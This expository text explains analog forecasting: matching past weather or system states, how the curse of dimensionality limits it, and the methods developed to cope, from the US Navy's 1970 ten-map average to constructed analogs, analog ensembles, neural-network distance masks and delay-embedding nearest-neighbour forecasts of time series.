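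The table also shows that the best matches become almost equally distant as the dimension rises. At dimension 2, the 25th-nearest analog is five times as far away as the nearest, but at dimension 13 it is only 28 percent farther. Platzer and colleagues found that the distances also vary less at random, because the standard deviation of r_k is about 1/(D√k) of its mean. For the nearest analog, that is 50 percent at dimension 2 and 8 percent at dimension 13. In a high-dimensional system, the nearest past state is therefore consistently a mediocre match, and many others are nearly as good, so using only the nearest one has little advantage.

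Platzer and colleagues tested how this affects forecasts, using Lorenz's 1996 model with 12 and with 20 variables. They estimated a dimension of about 8 for the smaller version and 12 for the larger. To make the nearest analogs about equally distant in both, they had to give the larger version a library 100 times as long, although its dimension was only 1.5 times as high. The forecast errors were then similar, between 15 and 40 percent of the typical distance between two random states. This supports the idea that forecast accuracy depends largely on the distance to the analogs.

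The best number of analogs differed between the two versions. In both, averaging only five successors gave the worst short-range forecasts, because the library states contained small measurement errors. At dimension 12, using 75 analogs instead of 15 made little difference, because the additional ones were hardly any farther away. At dimension 8, forecasts with 25 analogs were better than those with 50 or 75, and beyond the shortest range, so were forecasts with 5 or 15.

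Many uses of analogs require more than a few. Estimating the full range of possible rainfall totals over Paris, for example, may take at least 100 cases, while 10 may be enough for the average. For the k-th closest analog to match as well as the closest one did, the dimension has to be multiplied by 1 − ln k/ln M, where M is the number of states in the archive. With 10,000 states, a forecaster who could work with 10 dimensions using one analog can use only six or seven with 25 analogs. Forecasters can lower the dimension by describing each state with fewer quantities, but the formula does not show how much useful information they lose.

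### Winds off Brittany

Platzer and colleagues also applied their theory to winds over the sea around Brittany, in northwestern France. They used hourly winds for 2015 to 2019, reconstructed from observations and the regional weather model AROME. Each state consisted of 16,380 numbers, two wind components at each of 8,190 points. Five years contain more than 40,000 hours, but the wind changes slowly enough that the researchers counted these as only 1,500 to 3,000 independent states.

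They estimated a separate dimension for each hour from the distances to its 40 nearest analogs. The dimension is high if these distances are nearly equal and low if they grow quickly from the first to the 40th. Most values lay between 7 and 19, with an average of 16 and some above 25. According to the formula, the nearest analog among 2,000 independent states is about twice as far away at dimension 19 as at dimension 7. The same library can therefore be adequate for one day's wind but poor for another's.

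The results depended little on how distance was measured. Three other measures gave similar dimensions, and Platzer and colleagues proved that the choice of measure does not affect the dimension at very small distances. A forecaster can still improve forecasts by giving more weight to the quantities that matter most, but switching from one general-purpose distance formula to another will not remove the shortage of close matches.

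These estimates are uncertain. An earlier draft by Platzer and colleagues gave an average near 13 for the same data, and Smith's recommendation would require about 10²⁶ states to establish a dimension of 16. The values are best taken as describing how quickly matches become rarer at the distances found in this library. They may not hold at much smaller distances, which nobody could observe with five years of data.

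In theory, as the dimension grows without limit, the nearest and farthest states in a library become equally distant, and looking for the nearest one becomes pointless. Platzer and colleagues checked for this and found that the nearest analog was rarely more than 30 percent as far away as the farthest state, so searching was still worthwhile. For one winter day with strong winds from the west, the closest maps all resembled the target, but it was hard to tell which was best. This matches the formula, which predicts that at dimension 16 the eighth-nearest analog is only 14 percent farther away than the first.

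### The limit for other methods

The curse of dimensionality affects forecasts of both the wind over Brittany and the state of a company. Suppose a library contains M past cases, each with D independent characteristics and an outcome that depends on those characteristics and partly on chance. The relationship is smooth, in the limited sense that a small change in the characteristics never causes a sudden jump in the expected outcome. A forecaster predicts the outcome of a new case by averaging the outcomes of its k nearest neighbors.

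This average has two sources of error. The neighbors differ from the new case, and by the formula above their distance is about (k/M)^(1/D), so the squared error from this mismatch grows in proportion to (k/M)^(2/D). The outcomes also contain chance variation, and averaging reduces its contribution to the squared error in proportion to 1/k. A larger k therefore makes the first error worse and the second one better. The best compromise is a k that grows in proportion to M^(2/(2+D)), and the squared error then falls as

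M^(−2/(2+D)).

A standard theorem in statistics shows that no method can guarantee a faster rate for every relationship that is smooth in this sense. With D characteristics, halving the typical error, and so cutting the squared error to a quarter, takes 2^(2+D) times as many cases. This is 32 times as many with three characteristics, 256 times with six and 32,768 times with 13.

The guarantee has to cover even the most difficult smooth relationships, but many real ones are simpler. If the outcome changes in a straight line with each characteristic, a forecaster can fit that line, and halving the error takes only four times as many cases, whatever the dimension. Relationships that curve gently also allow faster rates if the method takes advantage of this. One such method, which Platzer and colleagues describe as effective, fits a line through the nearest analogs and their successors.

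The cases may also vary in fewer ways than the number of characteristics suggests. Describing the winds off Brittany took 16,380 numbers, but their dimension was about 16, and the formula uses the lower number. Nearest-neighbor forecasts benefit from this automatically. But if the cases vary in many ways and only two or three of these affect the outcome, the irrelevant characteristics still contribute to the distance, so the forecaster has to find out which characteristics matter and drop the rest.

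Forecasters can treat the parts of some systems separately. Matching all 12 pendulums at once would take a trillion observations, but a forecaster who knew they swung independently could predict each from its own record and combine the predictions. Tomorrow's weather in one place depends mainly on conditions nearby, so a match does not have to cover the whole hemisphere. Tides and other slowly changing quantities can be easier still, because they often have a low dimension.

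Cecconi and colleagues doubted that large datasets could replace this kind of knowledge. They criticized the *Wired* headline "The End of Theory" and argued that forecasting from observations alone becomes problematic once the dimension is even moderately large. They also cited a proof that recovering a system's equations from data is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

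Their paper appeared in 2012, and machine-learning models have since learned to forecast the weather accurately from a few decades of reanalyses. This doesn't contradict the library-size formula, because these models don't need to find a past state that matches the whole atmosphere. Many of them apply the same learned rules at every location, so a single global map provides thousands of examples. They also learn indirectly from a physical model, which helped to produce the reanalyses. But their success shows that high dimension is a much weaker barrier to learning how a system changes than to finding a past state that matches the current one.

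## How can weather be forecast from imperfect matches?

In 1969, the year Lorenz published his search, the US Navy's weather center in Monterey, California, began to forecast from past weather maps. The Navy needed forecasts 3 to 15 days ahead to route ships and plan operations, but the physical models of the time had no skill beyond a few days. Its forecasters soon learned that a single poor match gives a poor forecast. They and later researchers developed methods to cope with the shortage of good matches, but each has a drawback.

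### The Navy's average of ten maps

The center's library reached back to 1946. The center's first program picked the single past map most like today's and used what followed it as the forecast. In *Automated Long Range (Analog) Forecast Model*, McConathy and Thormeyer (1974) measure these matches by correlation, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. For large-scale features, the best match had an average correlation of only 0.70 to 0.75, and the forecasts only occasionally beat persistence and climatology.

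In July 1970 the center switched to a program that averaged ten maps:

1. Compare today's maps, near the ground and at about 5.5 km, with some 1,680 past dates from the same time of year.
2. Keep the 40 best dates, then drop those whose preceding ten days differed too much from the past ten days.
3. Average the ten best of the remaining dates, point by point.
4. To forecast a given number of days ahead, average the ten maps that came that many days later.

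The average looked more like today's map than any of the ten did. Its correlation was usually 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the best single map. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that each of k past maps has a correlation r with today's map, and that they differ from it in unrelated ways. The correlation of their average with today's map is then

r √[k / (1 + (k − 1)r²)].

With ten maps and r = 0.7, this is 0.95. The Navy's averages reached 0.95 in some regions in summer and winter, but fell as low as 0.75 in spring and autumn. One reason is that the differences were related. McConathy and Thormeyer noticed that on a given day most of the candidates tended to be wrong in the same part of the globe, and averaging cannot cancel an error that all the maps share.

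Averaging also weakens the highs and lows, because they lie in slightly different places on each map. Under the same assumptions, an average of ten maps is about 26 percent weaker than a real map. Most systems on the Navy's charts were 10 to 30 percent too weak, and the forecasts captured only about half of the overall change. Users also had to allow for timing errors of up to two days.

The table shows how often the forecasts were more accurate than each baseline.

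| Period | Forecasts | Better than persistence, days 1–5 | Better than climatology, days 1–5 | Better than climatology, days 6–10 | Better than climatology, days 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1970 to November 1972 | 192 | 75% | 81% | 29% | 19% |
| December 1972 to May 1974 | 164 | 84% | 97% | 51% | 29% |

McConathy and Thormeyer credit the improvement to a change in November 1972, when the program began to use more complete observations of the current weather. Even after the change, it beat climatology no more than about half the time on days 6 to 10. Persistence was more accurate for the first two days, so the system was most useful from about days 3 to 8. The two officers expected physical models to overtake it once satellites and faster computers arrived, as they later did.

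### Matching a smaller region

In the winter of 1971–72, the Navy center also made 34 two-week forecasts of which days would be rainy in Monterey, where it was based. Forecasts from past dates that matched the whole hemisphere were right on 61.7 percent of days in the first week, hardly better than the 60.9 percent from climatology. Forecasts from dates chosen for their match in nearby regions were right on 67.7 percent of days in the first week but only 56.2 percent in the second, which was worse than climatology. By then, Monterey's weather depended on conditions that had been far outside the matched regions two weeks earlier.

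Huug van den Dool's estimate of 10³⁰ years applies to the whole hemisphere. In 1989, he made regional matching into a systematic method. To forecast the weather at one point 12 hours ahead, he required a match only within about 900 km of that point, because a disturbance from outside the circle would have to travel at more than 75 km per hour to arrive in time.

He tested this on 3,000 winter forecasts of the 500-millibar height over West Virginia. An analog had to be within about 40 meters of the target state to beat persistence, and a library of only 15 years almost always contained one that close. The average distance was 33 meters, and a few percent of the matches were as close as the instruments could measure. Averaging the successors of the five nearest analogs gave a typical error of 52 meters. Forecast and observed heights, measured as departures from normal, had a correlation of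 0.95. Forecast and observed 12-hour changes had a correlation of 0.77, a more demanding test because heights often change little in half a day. Averaging had weakened the Navy's forecasts, but it did not weaken these, because the five analogs were close to the target state and therefore to one another.

Van den Dool built a forecast map for part of eastern North America by searching for analogs separately at each of 25 points. The analogs for different points came from different past dates, yet the combined map looked like real weather. He also found that when the weather that followed the analogs varied more from one analog to another, the forecast was usually less accurate, so a forecaster can tell in advance which forecasts to trust.

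Matching over a small area limits the forecast range. Disturbances can arrive from 1,800 km away in 24 hours, twice as far as in 12, so the area to match is four times as large. If the effective dimension grows in proportion to the area, the library-size formula raises the required number of states to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Van den Dool avoided this by forecasting in steps, treating the 12-hour forecast maps as new target states and finding local matches for them. The forecasts beat persistence by a wider margin at 24 hours than at 12, but each step adds a new mismatch to the errors of the previous ones.

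### Fewer patterns and longer averages

A forecaster can also keep the whole region and describe it with fewer numbers. Meteorologists often reduce a set of maps to its leading patterns. The first pattern accounts for as much of the variation between maps as any single pattern can, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of what remains. Over the North Atlantic, ten patterns account for about 80 percent of the variation in sea-level pressure (Yiou and Déandréis, 2019, *Stochastic ensemble climate forecast with an analogue model*). Van den Dool concluded in 1994 that 10 to 100 years of data would be very unlikely to contain a close match unless the forecaster settled for a small area or for only two or three patterns. But two maps that agree in three patterns may differ in all the others, including in the smaller storms that determine whether it rains in a particular town.

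Another option is to forecast an average over several days. Yiou and Déandréis did this for the temperature at five European weather stations and for the North Atlantic Oscillation, an index of how strongly westerly winds blow toward Europe. Their program found the 20 best matches for each day's pressure map since 1948. To make a forecast, it picked one of today's 20 matches at random and moved to the day after it. It then picked one of that day's matches, and so on, until it had a sequence of the required length. The random choice favored dates from the same part of the season. The program generated 100 such sequences, which gave a range of possible averages for the coming 5 to 80 days.

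For 1970 to 2010, the correlation between the forecast and observed values of the index was 0.65 to 0.82 for five-day averages and 0.45 to 0.77 for ten-day averages, depending on the season. It was still clearly above zero for 20-day averages, but Yiou and Déandréis found that most of that skill came from the first few days, so it does not show that the method could predict the weather on the twentieth day. After about 20 days the sequences drifted toward climatology. Scores for averages over more than 40 days mostly reflected the normal seasonal cycle.

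### Slow variables and tides

Some systems have slow, large motions and fast, small ones. A match that is poor for the system as a whole may then be good enough for the slow part. Cecconi and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of Lorenz's 1996 model in which ten fast variables y accompany each of five slow variables X:

dX_n/dt = X_{n−1}(X_{n+1} − X_{n−2}) − X_n + F − (hc/b) Σ_k y_{k,n}

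dy_{k,n}/dt = cb y_{k+1,n}(y_{k−1,n} − y_{k+2,n}) − c y_{k,n} + (hc/b) X_n.

The fast variables follow almost the same rule as the slow ones, but they change c times as quickly and are b times smaller. The last term in each equation links the two groups with strength h. The researchers set c to 10, tried b values of 20, 50 and 100, and counted how many of 10 million states lay within various distances of a target state.

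At very small distances, the number of matches fell as it would in a system of dimension 10. At distances greater than about 1/b of the attractor's size (5 percent for b = 20), it fell as in a system of dimension 3. The fast variables are too small to have much effect on whether two states are that close, so only the slow ones have to match. The library-size formula gives about 11,000 states for a match at 5 percent if the dimension is 3.1, the value measured at large distances, and nearly 6 trillion if it is 9.8, the value for the full system. The mismatch in the slow variables also grows about ten times more slowly than the full system's Lyapunov exponent implies, so the forecast stays useful for longer. The forecast gives almost no information about the fast variables, which is a serious loss if they include thunderstorms.

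Cecconi and colleagues explain the success of tide prediction in the same way. The effective dimension of the water level is low enough for a harbor's own records to contain good matches. Small differences in water level still grow by a factor of 2.7 in about five hours, so matching alone could forecast only a few hours ahead. Tide tables forecast much further ahead because they instead use fitted oscillations with periods set by the motions of the Moon and Sun.

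### Constructed analogs

The Navy gave each of its ten maps the same weight. A forecaster can often get much closer to the target state by choosing the weights. Van den Dool proposed this kind of weighted combination, called a constructed analog, in 1994.

Let x be the target state and a₁ to a_M the past states, all expressed as departures from normal. The forecaster looks for the weights w₁ to w_M that make the combination as close as possible to the target state. This is a least-squares problem:

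minimize ‖x − Σ_i w_i a_i‖².

At the minimum, a small change in any weight makes no difference to the sum of squares, which gives one linear equation for each past state:

Σ_j (a_i · a_j) w_j = a_i · x.

The dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers in two states and adding the products. The forecaster solves for the weights and then applies them to the successors, which gives the forecast Σ_i w_i s(a_i).

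Some of the weights are usually negative. A negative weight can remove an influence that was present in a past year but is absent today. In an invented example, the eastern Pacific is now 2 °C warmer than normal and the Indian Ocean is normal. In past year A, the Pacific was 2 °C warm and the Indian Ocean 1 °C warm, and three months later the Pacific was still 1.5 °C warm. In past year B, the Pacific was normal and the Indian Ocean 2 °C warm, and three months later the Pacific was 0.6 °C warm. Year A is the better match, but its Indian Ocean was too warm. Year B shows the effect of a warm Indian Ocean alone, so subtracting half of year B from year A removes that effect and reproduces today's temperatures exactly. The same weights give a forecast of 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 °C for the Pacific in three months.

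Combining past weather states to make a forecast works only if their influences add up and scale. Half as much unusual warmth in the Indian Ocean must have half the effect, and unusual cold must have the opposite effect to unusual warmth. If the system follows these linear rules over the forecast interval, a combination that exactly matches the target state gives an exact forecast. Real weather is only roughly linear, and only for small departures or short intervals. The combination may also not be a possible state of the atmosphere. Averaging a map with a deep storm over Ireland and one with a deep storm over Norway produces two shallow storms, which would behave differently from either deep storm.

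The weights can also magnify random errors. If each successor contains an independent random error of typical size σ, the forecast's typical error is σ√(Σ w_i²). This is 0.32σ for a plain average of ten cases, 1.12σ for weights of 1 and −0.5, and 6.4σ for weights of 5 and −4. Large weights of opposite sign often appear when two past states are nearly alike, because only a large multiple of their small difference can make up for what the match lacks. Forecasters can keep the weights smaller by adding a penalty μ Σ w_i² to the quantity they minimize, though this makes the match slightly worse.

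Forecasters have mainly used constructed analogs for slow parts of the climate, where the linear assumption is more plausible. *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA)*, by the Climate Prediction Center at NOAA (the US agency for weather and oceans), describes one based on sea-surface temperatures. Its target state consists of the strengths of five leading patterns in each of the four preceding three-month periods, or 20 numbers. With more than 20 independent past years, many different sets of weights would match those numbers exactly, so the Center can call the match "as close as desired". A perfect match is therefore no evidence that the forecast will be good. Only a test on later data can show whether the weights capture anything real. In one early test, van den Dool estimated surface weather in the United States from pressure maps of the same date, and constructed analogs were conclusively better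 than natural ones. That test involved no forecasting, so it shows only that the combinations resembled the target states in more than the quantities used to choose them.

### Matching past forecasts

Physical models overtook analogs for forecasts a few days ahead, but they make systematic errors. For example, a model may consistently predict too much rain in one valley because its map of the terrain is too coarse. Forecasters can correct such errors by searching for past forecasts that resemble today's, then looking up the weather that followed each one.

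Matching today's forecast with past ones requires a long series of forecasts from one unchanged model, and weather services change their models often. Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen, in *Reforecasts* (2006), therefore used a 1998 model to make a forecast from every day since 1979. Each forecast consisted of 15 runs from slightly different starting states. To forecast rainfall in one part of the United States, they compared the average of today's 15 runs at 16 neighboring grid points with the averages from other years, using only forecasts made for the same number of days ahead and within 45 days of the same calendar date. They collected the rainfall observed on the 75 best-matching occasions. If more than 10 mm had fallen on 50 of them, the forecast probability of more than 10 mm was 67 percent.

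A storm in late December 1996 shows how the correction works. The model predicted record rainfall at Mount Shasta in California and at Medford in Oregon. At Mount Shasta, past forecasts of heavy rain had usually been too low, so the matched observations raised the forecast. At Medford, which is sheltered by mountains that the model could not resolve, past forecasts had been too high, so the same procedure lowered the forecast.

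Hamill and colleagues compared these analog forecasts with those of the US weather service for the winters of 2002 and 2003. The analog forecasts were much more skillful, especially for more than 25 mm of rain in a day, even though the weather service used a model with finer detail. Most of the gain came from telling wet situations apart from dry ones rather than from adjusting the probabilities. For a threshold of 2.5 mm, a three-year library was almost as good as a 24-year one. For 25 mm, the longer library was noticeably better, because heavy rain is rare and a short library contains few forecasts of it. A library of any length still cannot supply a rainfall amount larger than the largest it contains.

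Luca Delle Monache and colleagues developed the idea further in 2013 under the name analog ensemble. Their method needs only a single run of the model for each forecast, not 15, and it treats each weather station separately. The distance between today's forecast F for time t and a past forecast A for time t′ is

d(F, A) = Σ_i (w_i/σ_i) √[ Σ_{j=−1}^{1} (F_{i,t+j} − A_{i,t′+j})² ].

Here i runs over the variables that the forecaster compares, such as wind speed, wind direction and pressure. The weight w_i reflects how useful a variable is, and dividing by σ_i, the typical spread of its past forecasts, puts all the variables on the same scale. The inner sum covers the time of interest and the time steps just before and after it, so a forecast of rising wind does not match one of falling wind. The procedure is then:

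1. Run the model once to get today's forecast.
2. For one station and one forecast time, calculate the distance to every past forecast for that station made equally far ahead.
3. Take the 20 or so past forecasts with the smallest distances.
4. Use what the station recorded on those occasions as the range of possible outcomes.
5. Repeat for every other station and forecast time.

Delle Monache and colleagues tested the analog ensemble on forecasts of wind speed and temperature up to 48 hours ahead, at 550 US stations from April to July 2011. They had only 12 to 15 months of past forecasts from a Canadian model. The analog ensemble was as good as, or better than, a statistically corrected 21-run regional ensemble, and it took less computation.

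A library this short is enough because the model has already calculated how the whole atmosphere will develop, so the search has to match only a few forecast variables at one place. Each observation also comes from the time that its paired forecast was for, so chaos has no time to enlarge the mismatch. The analogs only have to show how the real weather tends to differ from the model's forecast.

The library of past forecasts is valid for only one version of the model, because a new version makes different errors. The assumption of unchanging rules therefore applies here to the model instead of the atmosphere. Hamill and colleagues suggested running a simplified model alongside the main one and updating the simplified model every few years. In their example it needed one thirty-second of the main model's computing power, so 16 years of past forecasts would take as much computing as six months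 of the main forecasts. When each place is searched separately, the fifth outcome for one town and the fifth for the next may come from different dates, so the results do not show how likely both towns are to flood together.

### Borrowing past states from simulations

For forecasts months or years ahead, the observed record is very short. Thermometer records that cover much of the globe contain fewer than 200 annual maps. Climate models can provide far more. The forecaster searches the simulated states for those most like the real present, called model-analogs, and uses what happened next in the simulation to make the forecast.

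Fernandez and Barnes (2025), in *Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework*, assembled 465 simulations from 29 climate models, with over 100,000 annual maps of air temperature, roughly 600 times the observed record. If the maps were independent, the nearest analog would be about 2.9 times closer than in the observed record at an effective dimension of 6, but only 1.6 times closer at 13. Simulations therefore help most with slow, large-scale quantities, which usually have few dimensions.

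Many of the simulations continue to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario, so they include years warmer than any on record. A forecast for 2026 can come from a different simulated year. If a model warms too fast, its simulated 2015 may be the best match for the real 2025.

But a close match in a simulation is useful only if the simulated climate changes in the same way as the real one. If a model's El Niño events end too early, so will the forecasts based on them, no matter how large the library is. Fernandez and Barnes expressed each simulation as departures from its own average for 1961 to 1990, so a model that is always 1 °C too cold can still provide good analogs. This does not correct errors in how the simulated climate changes over time, but using 29 models reduces the dependence on any one of them.

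### Learning where a match matters

The usual distance formula weights every place equally. For next year's temperature in India, a difference in the tropical Pacific probably matters more than one in Siberia. A forecaster who knows this can leave Siberia out, but such knowledge is often incomplete. Recent studies train a neural network on simulations to learn how much each place matters.

The network has a weight w_g for each of the G cells of a global grid. Together these weights form a mask. The weighted distance between two maps a and x is

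d_w(a, x) = (1/G) Σ_g w_g² (a_g − x_g)².

During training, the program draws two simulated maps and calculates the weighted distance between them. From this number alone, the network predicts how much the two simulations will differ in the target region after the forecast interval. The program compares the prediction with the true difference, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this with another pair. A cell gains weight if differences there tend to precede differences in the target region. After training, the forecaster no longer needs the network and uses the learned distance in an ordinary analog search.

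Fernandez and Barnes used this method to forecast annual temperatures one to ten years ahead in the western United States, the Amazon, northern Europe, southern India and the Great Lakes region of Africa. They compared the learned mask with equal weights everywhere (a global match) and with weights only in the target region (a regional match), using the 30 best analogs each time. They also compared it with a forecast that skipped matching and used every simulation's value for the year being forecast. The scores below are for 1931 to 2023. A skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to that of climatology, here the preceding 30 years, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and one as accurate as climatology scores 0.

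| Method | Skill of the full range of outcomes | Skill of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 0.128 | 0.256 |
| Global match | 0.107 | 0.251 |
| Regional match | 0.087 | 0.152 |
| All simulations, no matching | −0.221 | 0.337 |

The learned mask was the best way to choose analogs, but its lead over the global match was small. A forecaster who needed only the average would have done better to use all the simulations, whose average follows the warming trend closely. But the individual simulations spread too widely around that average. Matching narrows the spread, which is why the analogs score higher in the first column.

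Part of the skill in the table comes from a weak baseline. In a warming climate, the average of the past 30 years is too cold as a forecast for the next ten. Fernandez and Barnes found higher skill in recent decades largely because this baseline had become worse. A stricter comparison is with physical climate models started from observed conditions, which take a lot of computing power. For 1994 to 2018, 70 analogs performed about as well as 70 runs of four such models. The analogs were better for the western United States and the Amazon at ranges beyond one year, while the physical models were better for the African region.

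In *AI-Informed Model-Analogs*, Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025) applied the method to forecasts one or two months ahead. They removed the long-term warming from the data so it could not contribute to their scores. They drew their library from 19 simulations with a single climate model, CESM2, and used 14 others to train and test the mask. They also tested the forecasts on a reanalysis of the real weather from 1940 to 2024.

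The first task was to forecast monthly summer temperature in the US Midwest. On the reanalysis, the learned mask raised the skill score for the size of the error by 51 percent and the score for the full range of outcomes by 48 percent, compared with older ways of choosing analogs and simple baselines. The improvement was smaller than these percentages suggest, because skill at this range is low. For example, a score that rises from 0.10 to 0.15 has grown by half, but the error has fallen only from 90 to 85 percent of climatology's. The advantage was greater when the forecast was for unusually hot or cold weather, so a forecaster can tell in advance when to expect a larger advantage.

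The second task was to forecast whether winter winds in the North Atlantic jet stream would be weak, average or strong at each point. On the reanalysis, the mask improved the skill of the category forecasts by only 1 percent, but improved the skill of the probability forecasts by 13 percent. The best results needed 400 analogs, compared with 50 for the Midwest. Landsberg and colleagues then set parts of the mask to zero to see which parts mattered. Removing surface temperatures hurt the forecasts more than removing the winds themselves, and removing the Northern Hemisphere or the ocean temperatures was among the most damaging changes. The mask also gave high weight to the part of the Pacific where El Niño develops, which earlier research had linked to Atlantic winds.

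A mask makes the method easier to check because a meteorologist can see whether it highlights plausible places. But the network needs many more examples than the observed record contains, so it learns from simulations and may pick up relationships that exist only in the simulations. Fernandez and Barnes tried to correct this by continuing the training on observations from 1956 to 1998, but the forecasts hardly changed. The simulations' errors may not have mattered much, or four decades of observations may have been too few to correct them.

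### Analogs beside physical and AI models in 2026

For forecasts of the coming days, weather services rely on physical models and increasingly on AI models, both of which are more accurate than an analog search through past weather. Yiou and Déandréis say that their analog system cannot beat a full physical model. They propose it as a tougher baseline than persistence or climatology, because it runs on a personal computer and any model that needs much more computing power should do better. Rainfall over the next few hours may be an exception, since they cite a 2015 study in which analogs outperformed physical models at that range.

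At ranges of months to years, the gap is much smaller. The learned masks performed about as well as physical models started from observed conditions for yearly temperatures, and about as well as operational models for monthly temperatures in a limited comparison. Physical models have little skill at these ranges, so matching them takes little skill. One system built on CESM2, for example, had almost no skill in predicting summer temperatures in the Midwest one to three months ahead. The main advantage of analogs here is that the simulations already exist, so a forecaster can draw 50 or 500 outcomes from them with little extra computation.

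Some AI systems now use analogs too. *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling* (Miralles, 2026) uses them to add local detail for the Nordic countries to global weather maps. A neural network first estimates the regional weather on a grid with points 2.5 km apart. The coarse global map doesn't contain enough information to determine every detail, so the estimate differs from the true weather. The system stores these differences for 1,000 past dates. For a new map, it finds the 64 dates with the most similar global weather, picks 20 at random and takes the stored difference from each. A second network then adjusts each difference to fit the current weather, producing 20 possible versions of the local detail.

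Generative AI systems of this kind usually build realistic weather patterns from random noise, but starting from the matched dates gave smaller errors. On 96 test cases from 2025, the 20 versions together also scored better than the first network's single estimate for all 81 weather variables, although errors remained in rainfall variability and humidity extremes. Each version takes about 12 seconds to produce. The system can use poor matches because the second network corrects them, so the past dates only have to provide a realistic starting point. Miralles tested it on maps of the current weather, not on forecasts, so the results do not show whether analogs would improve an AI forecast several days ahead.

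## How is a time series forecast from its nearest neighbors?

Many forecasters have only one number for each day or month, such as the height of a river or a city's count of measles cases, rather than the thousands in a weather map. One number seldom describes the whole state of a system, so a forecaster can instead treat several successive values of the series as the state. This is called delay embedding.

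### Several values in place of one

The tent map, a toy model of chaos, shows why extra past values help. Its variable x lies between 0 and 1. If x is below 1/2, the next value is 2x, and otherwise it is 2(1 − x). Suppose a forecaster sees only the changes in x, and the latest change was +0.2. If x went from 0.2 to 0.4, the next change will be +0.4. But if x went from 0.6 to 0.8, the next change will be −0.4. The forecaster can tell which happened from the change before that, which must have been +0.1 or −0.7 in the first case and +0.3 or −0.1 in the second.

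In general, the forecaster describes the state at time t by m values of a series z, spaced τ steps apart:

(z_t, z_{t−τ}, …, z_{t−(m−1)τ}).

This list is a delay vector, and m is its embedding dimension, often loosely called the number of lags.

In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that delay vectors can replace the full state of a deterministic system. If the states form a smooth set of dimension D and each delay vector has more than 2D values, then different states produce different delay vectors, except for unusual systems or measurements. Each delay vector therefore determines the next one. Later mathematicians extended the theorem to fractal attractors. Under the extended theorem, five values are enough for Lorenz's 1963 model, whose attractor has a dimension of about 2.06.

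The factor of two comes from the need to avoid crossings, where two different states have the same delay vector. A system with D = 1 traces out a curve. If m = 2, the curve lies in a plane and may cross itself, and bending it slightly moves the crossing without removing it. If m = 3, a slight bend is enough to separate the two strands. For larger D, the crossings typically form a set of dimension 2D − m, so there are none once m exceeds 2D.

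Forecasting the series takes fewer values than reconstructing the state. Schroer, Sauer, Ott and Yorke conjectured in 1998 that the number of values, m, only has to exceed D. Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak proved a general version of this in *Prediction of dynamical systems from time-delayed measurements with self-intersections* (2022). When m lies between D and 2D, crossings may exist, but a target state has zero probability of falling exactly on one. It may still fall near one, and then a search within a distance ε can return neighbors from two unrelated parts of the attractor. They also showed that the share of target states with large errors shrinks roughly as ε^(m−D) or faster. For the Lorenz model, halving ε about halves this bound with three values and quarters it with four.

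Takens' theorem assumes exact measurements and rules that never change. It also allows exceptions, including one of the three variables in Lorenz's 1963 model. That variable has the same history in two mirror-image states, so no number of its past values can distinguish them, although those values are enough to forecast the variable itself. The theorem gives no minimum record length. Delay embedding does not lower the effective dimension, so close matches remain just as rare. Two very different states can also have nearly identical delay vectors, and a little measurement noise is then enough to confuse them.

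### A forecast by hand

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose m and τ, and cut the library into overlapping delay vectors.
2. Put all the quantities in the vectors on a common scale.
3. Discard vectors that are too close in time to the target.
4. Calculate the distance from each remaining vector to the target and keep the k nearest.
5. Average their successors, with more weight on the nearer ones if desired.
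6. Repeat this for many later dates and score the forecasts.

Suppose the library is the series 3, 5, 8, 4, 2, 3, 6, 9, 5, 2, and the two latest values, from some later time, are 4 and 6. With m = 2 and τ = 1, the target is (4, 6). The library contains eight pairs of consecutive values with a known next value.

| Pair | Distance from (4, 6) | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | 1.00 | 9 |
| (3, 5) | 1.41 | 8 |
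| (5, 8) | 2.24 | 4 |
| (2, 3) | 3.61 | 6 |
| (6, 9) | 3.61 | 5 |
| (4, 2) | 4.00 | 3 |
| (8, 4) | 4.47 | 2 |
| (9, 5) | 5.10 | 2 |

With k = 1, the forecast is 9, the value that followed (3, 6). With k = 2, it is 8.5, the average of 9 and 8.

Forecasters rarely know D, so they usually try several values of m and keep the one that forecasts best. Park, Sugihara and Deyle (2026), in *Empirical Dynamic Modeling*, did this for changes in the tent map, using a library of 100 values to forecast 300 later ones. The correlation between forecast and actual changes was 0.85 with m = 1, 0.96 with m = 2 and 0.58 with m = 10. With m = 1, the ambiguity described above remains, and with m = 10, a library of 100 contains few stretches that match in all ten values. A thesis, *Prediction in Projection* (2018), reports that vectors too short for a complete reconstruction can forecast as well as or better than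 longer ones, with much less work.

The delay τ also matters, because successive values are almost identical and add little if it is very short, while chaos erases most of the connection between them if it is very long. *Optimal reconstruction of dynamical systems* (2012) proposes choosing the delay that amplifies measurement noise least. For the Mackey–Glass equation, in which a quantity's rate of change depends on its own value some time earlier, this rule gave a delay of 10 steps, compared with 22 from the standard rule. Both rules chose m = 4, so the new rule's vectors covered 30 steps of history instead of 66.

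Rescaling a single series does not change which neighbors are nearest, because every value in the vector has the same units. Rescaling is essential when the forecaster combines several series, such as temperature and fish catches. Park and colleagues note that when random outside influences act on a system, such combinations often describe it better than the lags of one series.

In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) forecast by copying what came after the single best match. To keep out neighbors from the immediate past, they exclude as many of the latest vectors as there are values in each vector. In *Detecting nonlinearity and chaos in epidemic data*, Ellner, Gallant and Theiler added the time of year to their epidemic forecasting model as a sine and a cosine, instead of searching only the same season. The model then needed fewer past case counts.

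To forecast several steps ahead, the forecaster can look up what happened that many steps after each neighbor, or forecast one step, add the result to the delay vector and search again. *Chaotic time series Part II* (Lillekjendlie, Kugiumtzis and Christophersen, 1994) reports that early researchers argued that repeated short steps are more accurate. The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), shows why. A graph of the next value against the present one has a single hump, but a graph of the value six steps ahead has 32, and the library must contain neighbors on each one.

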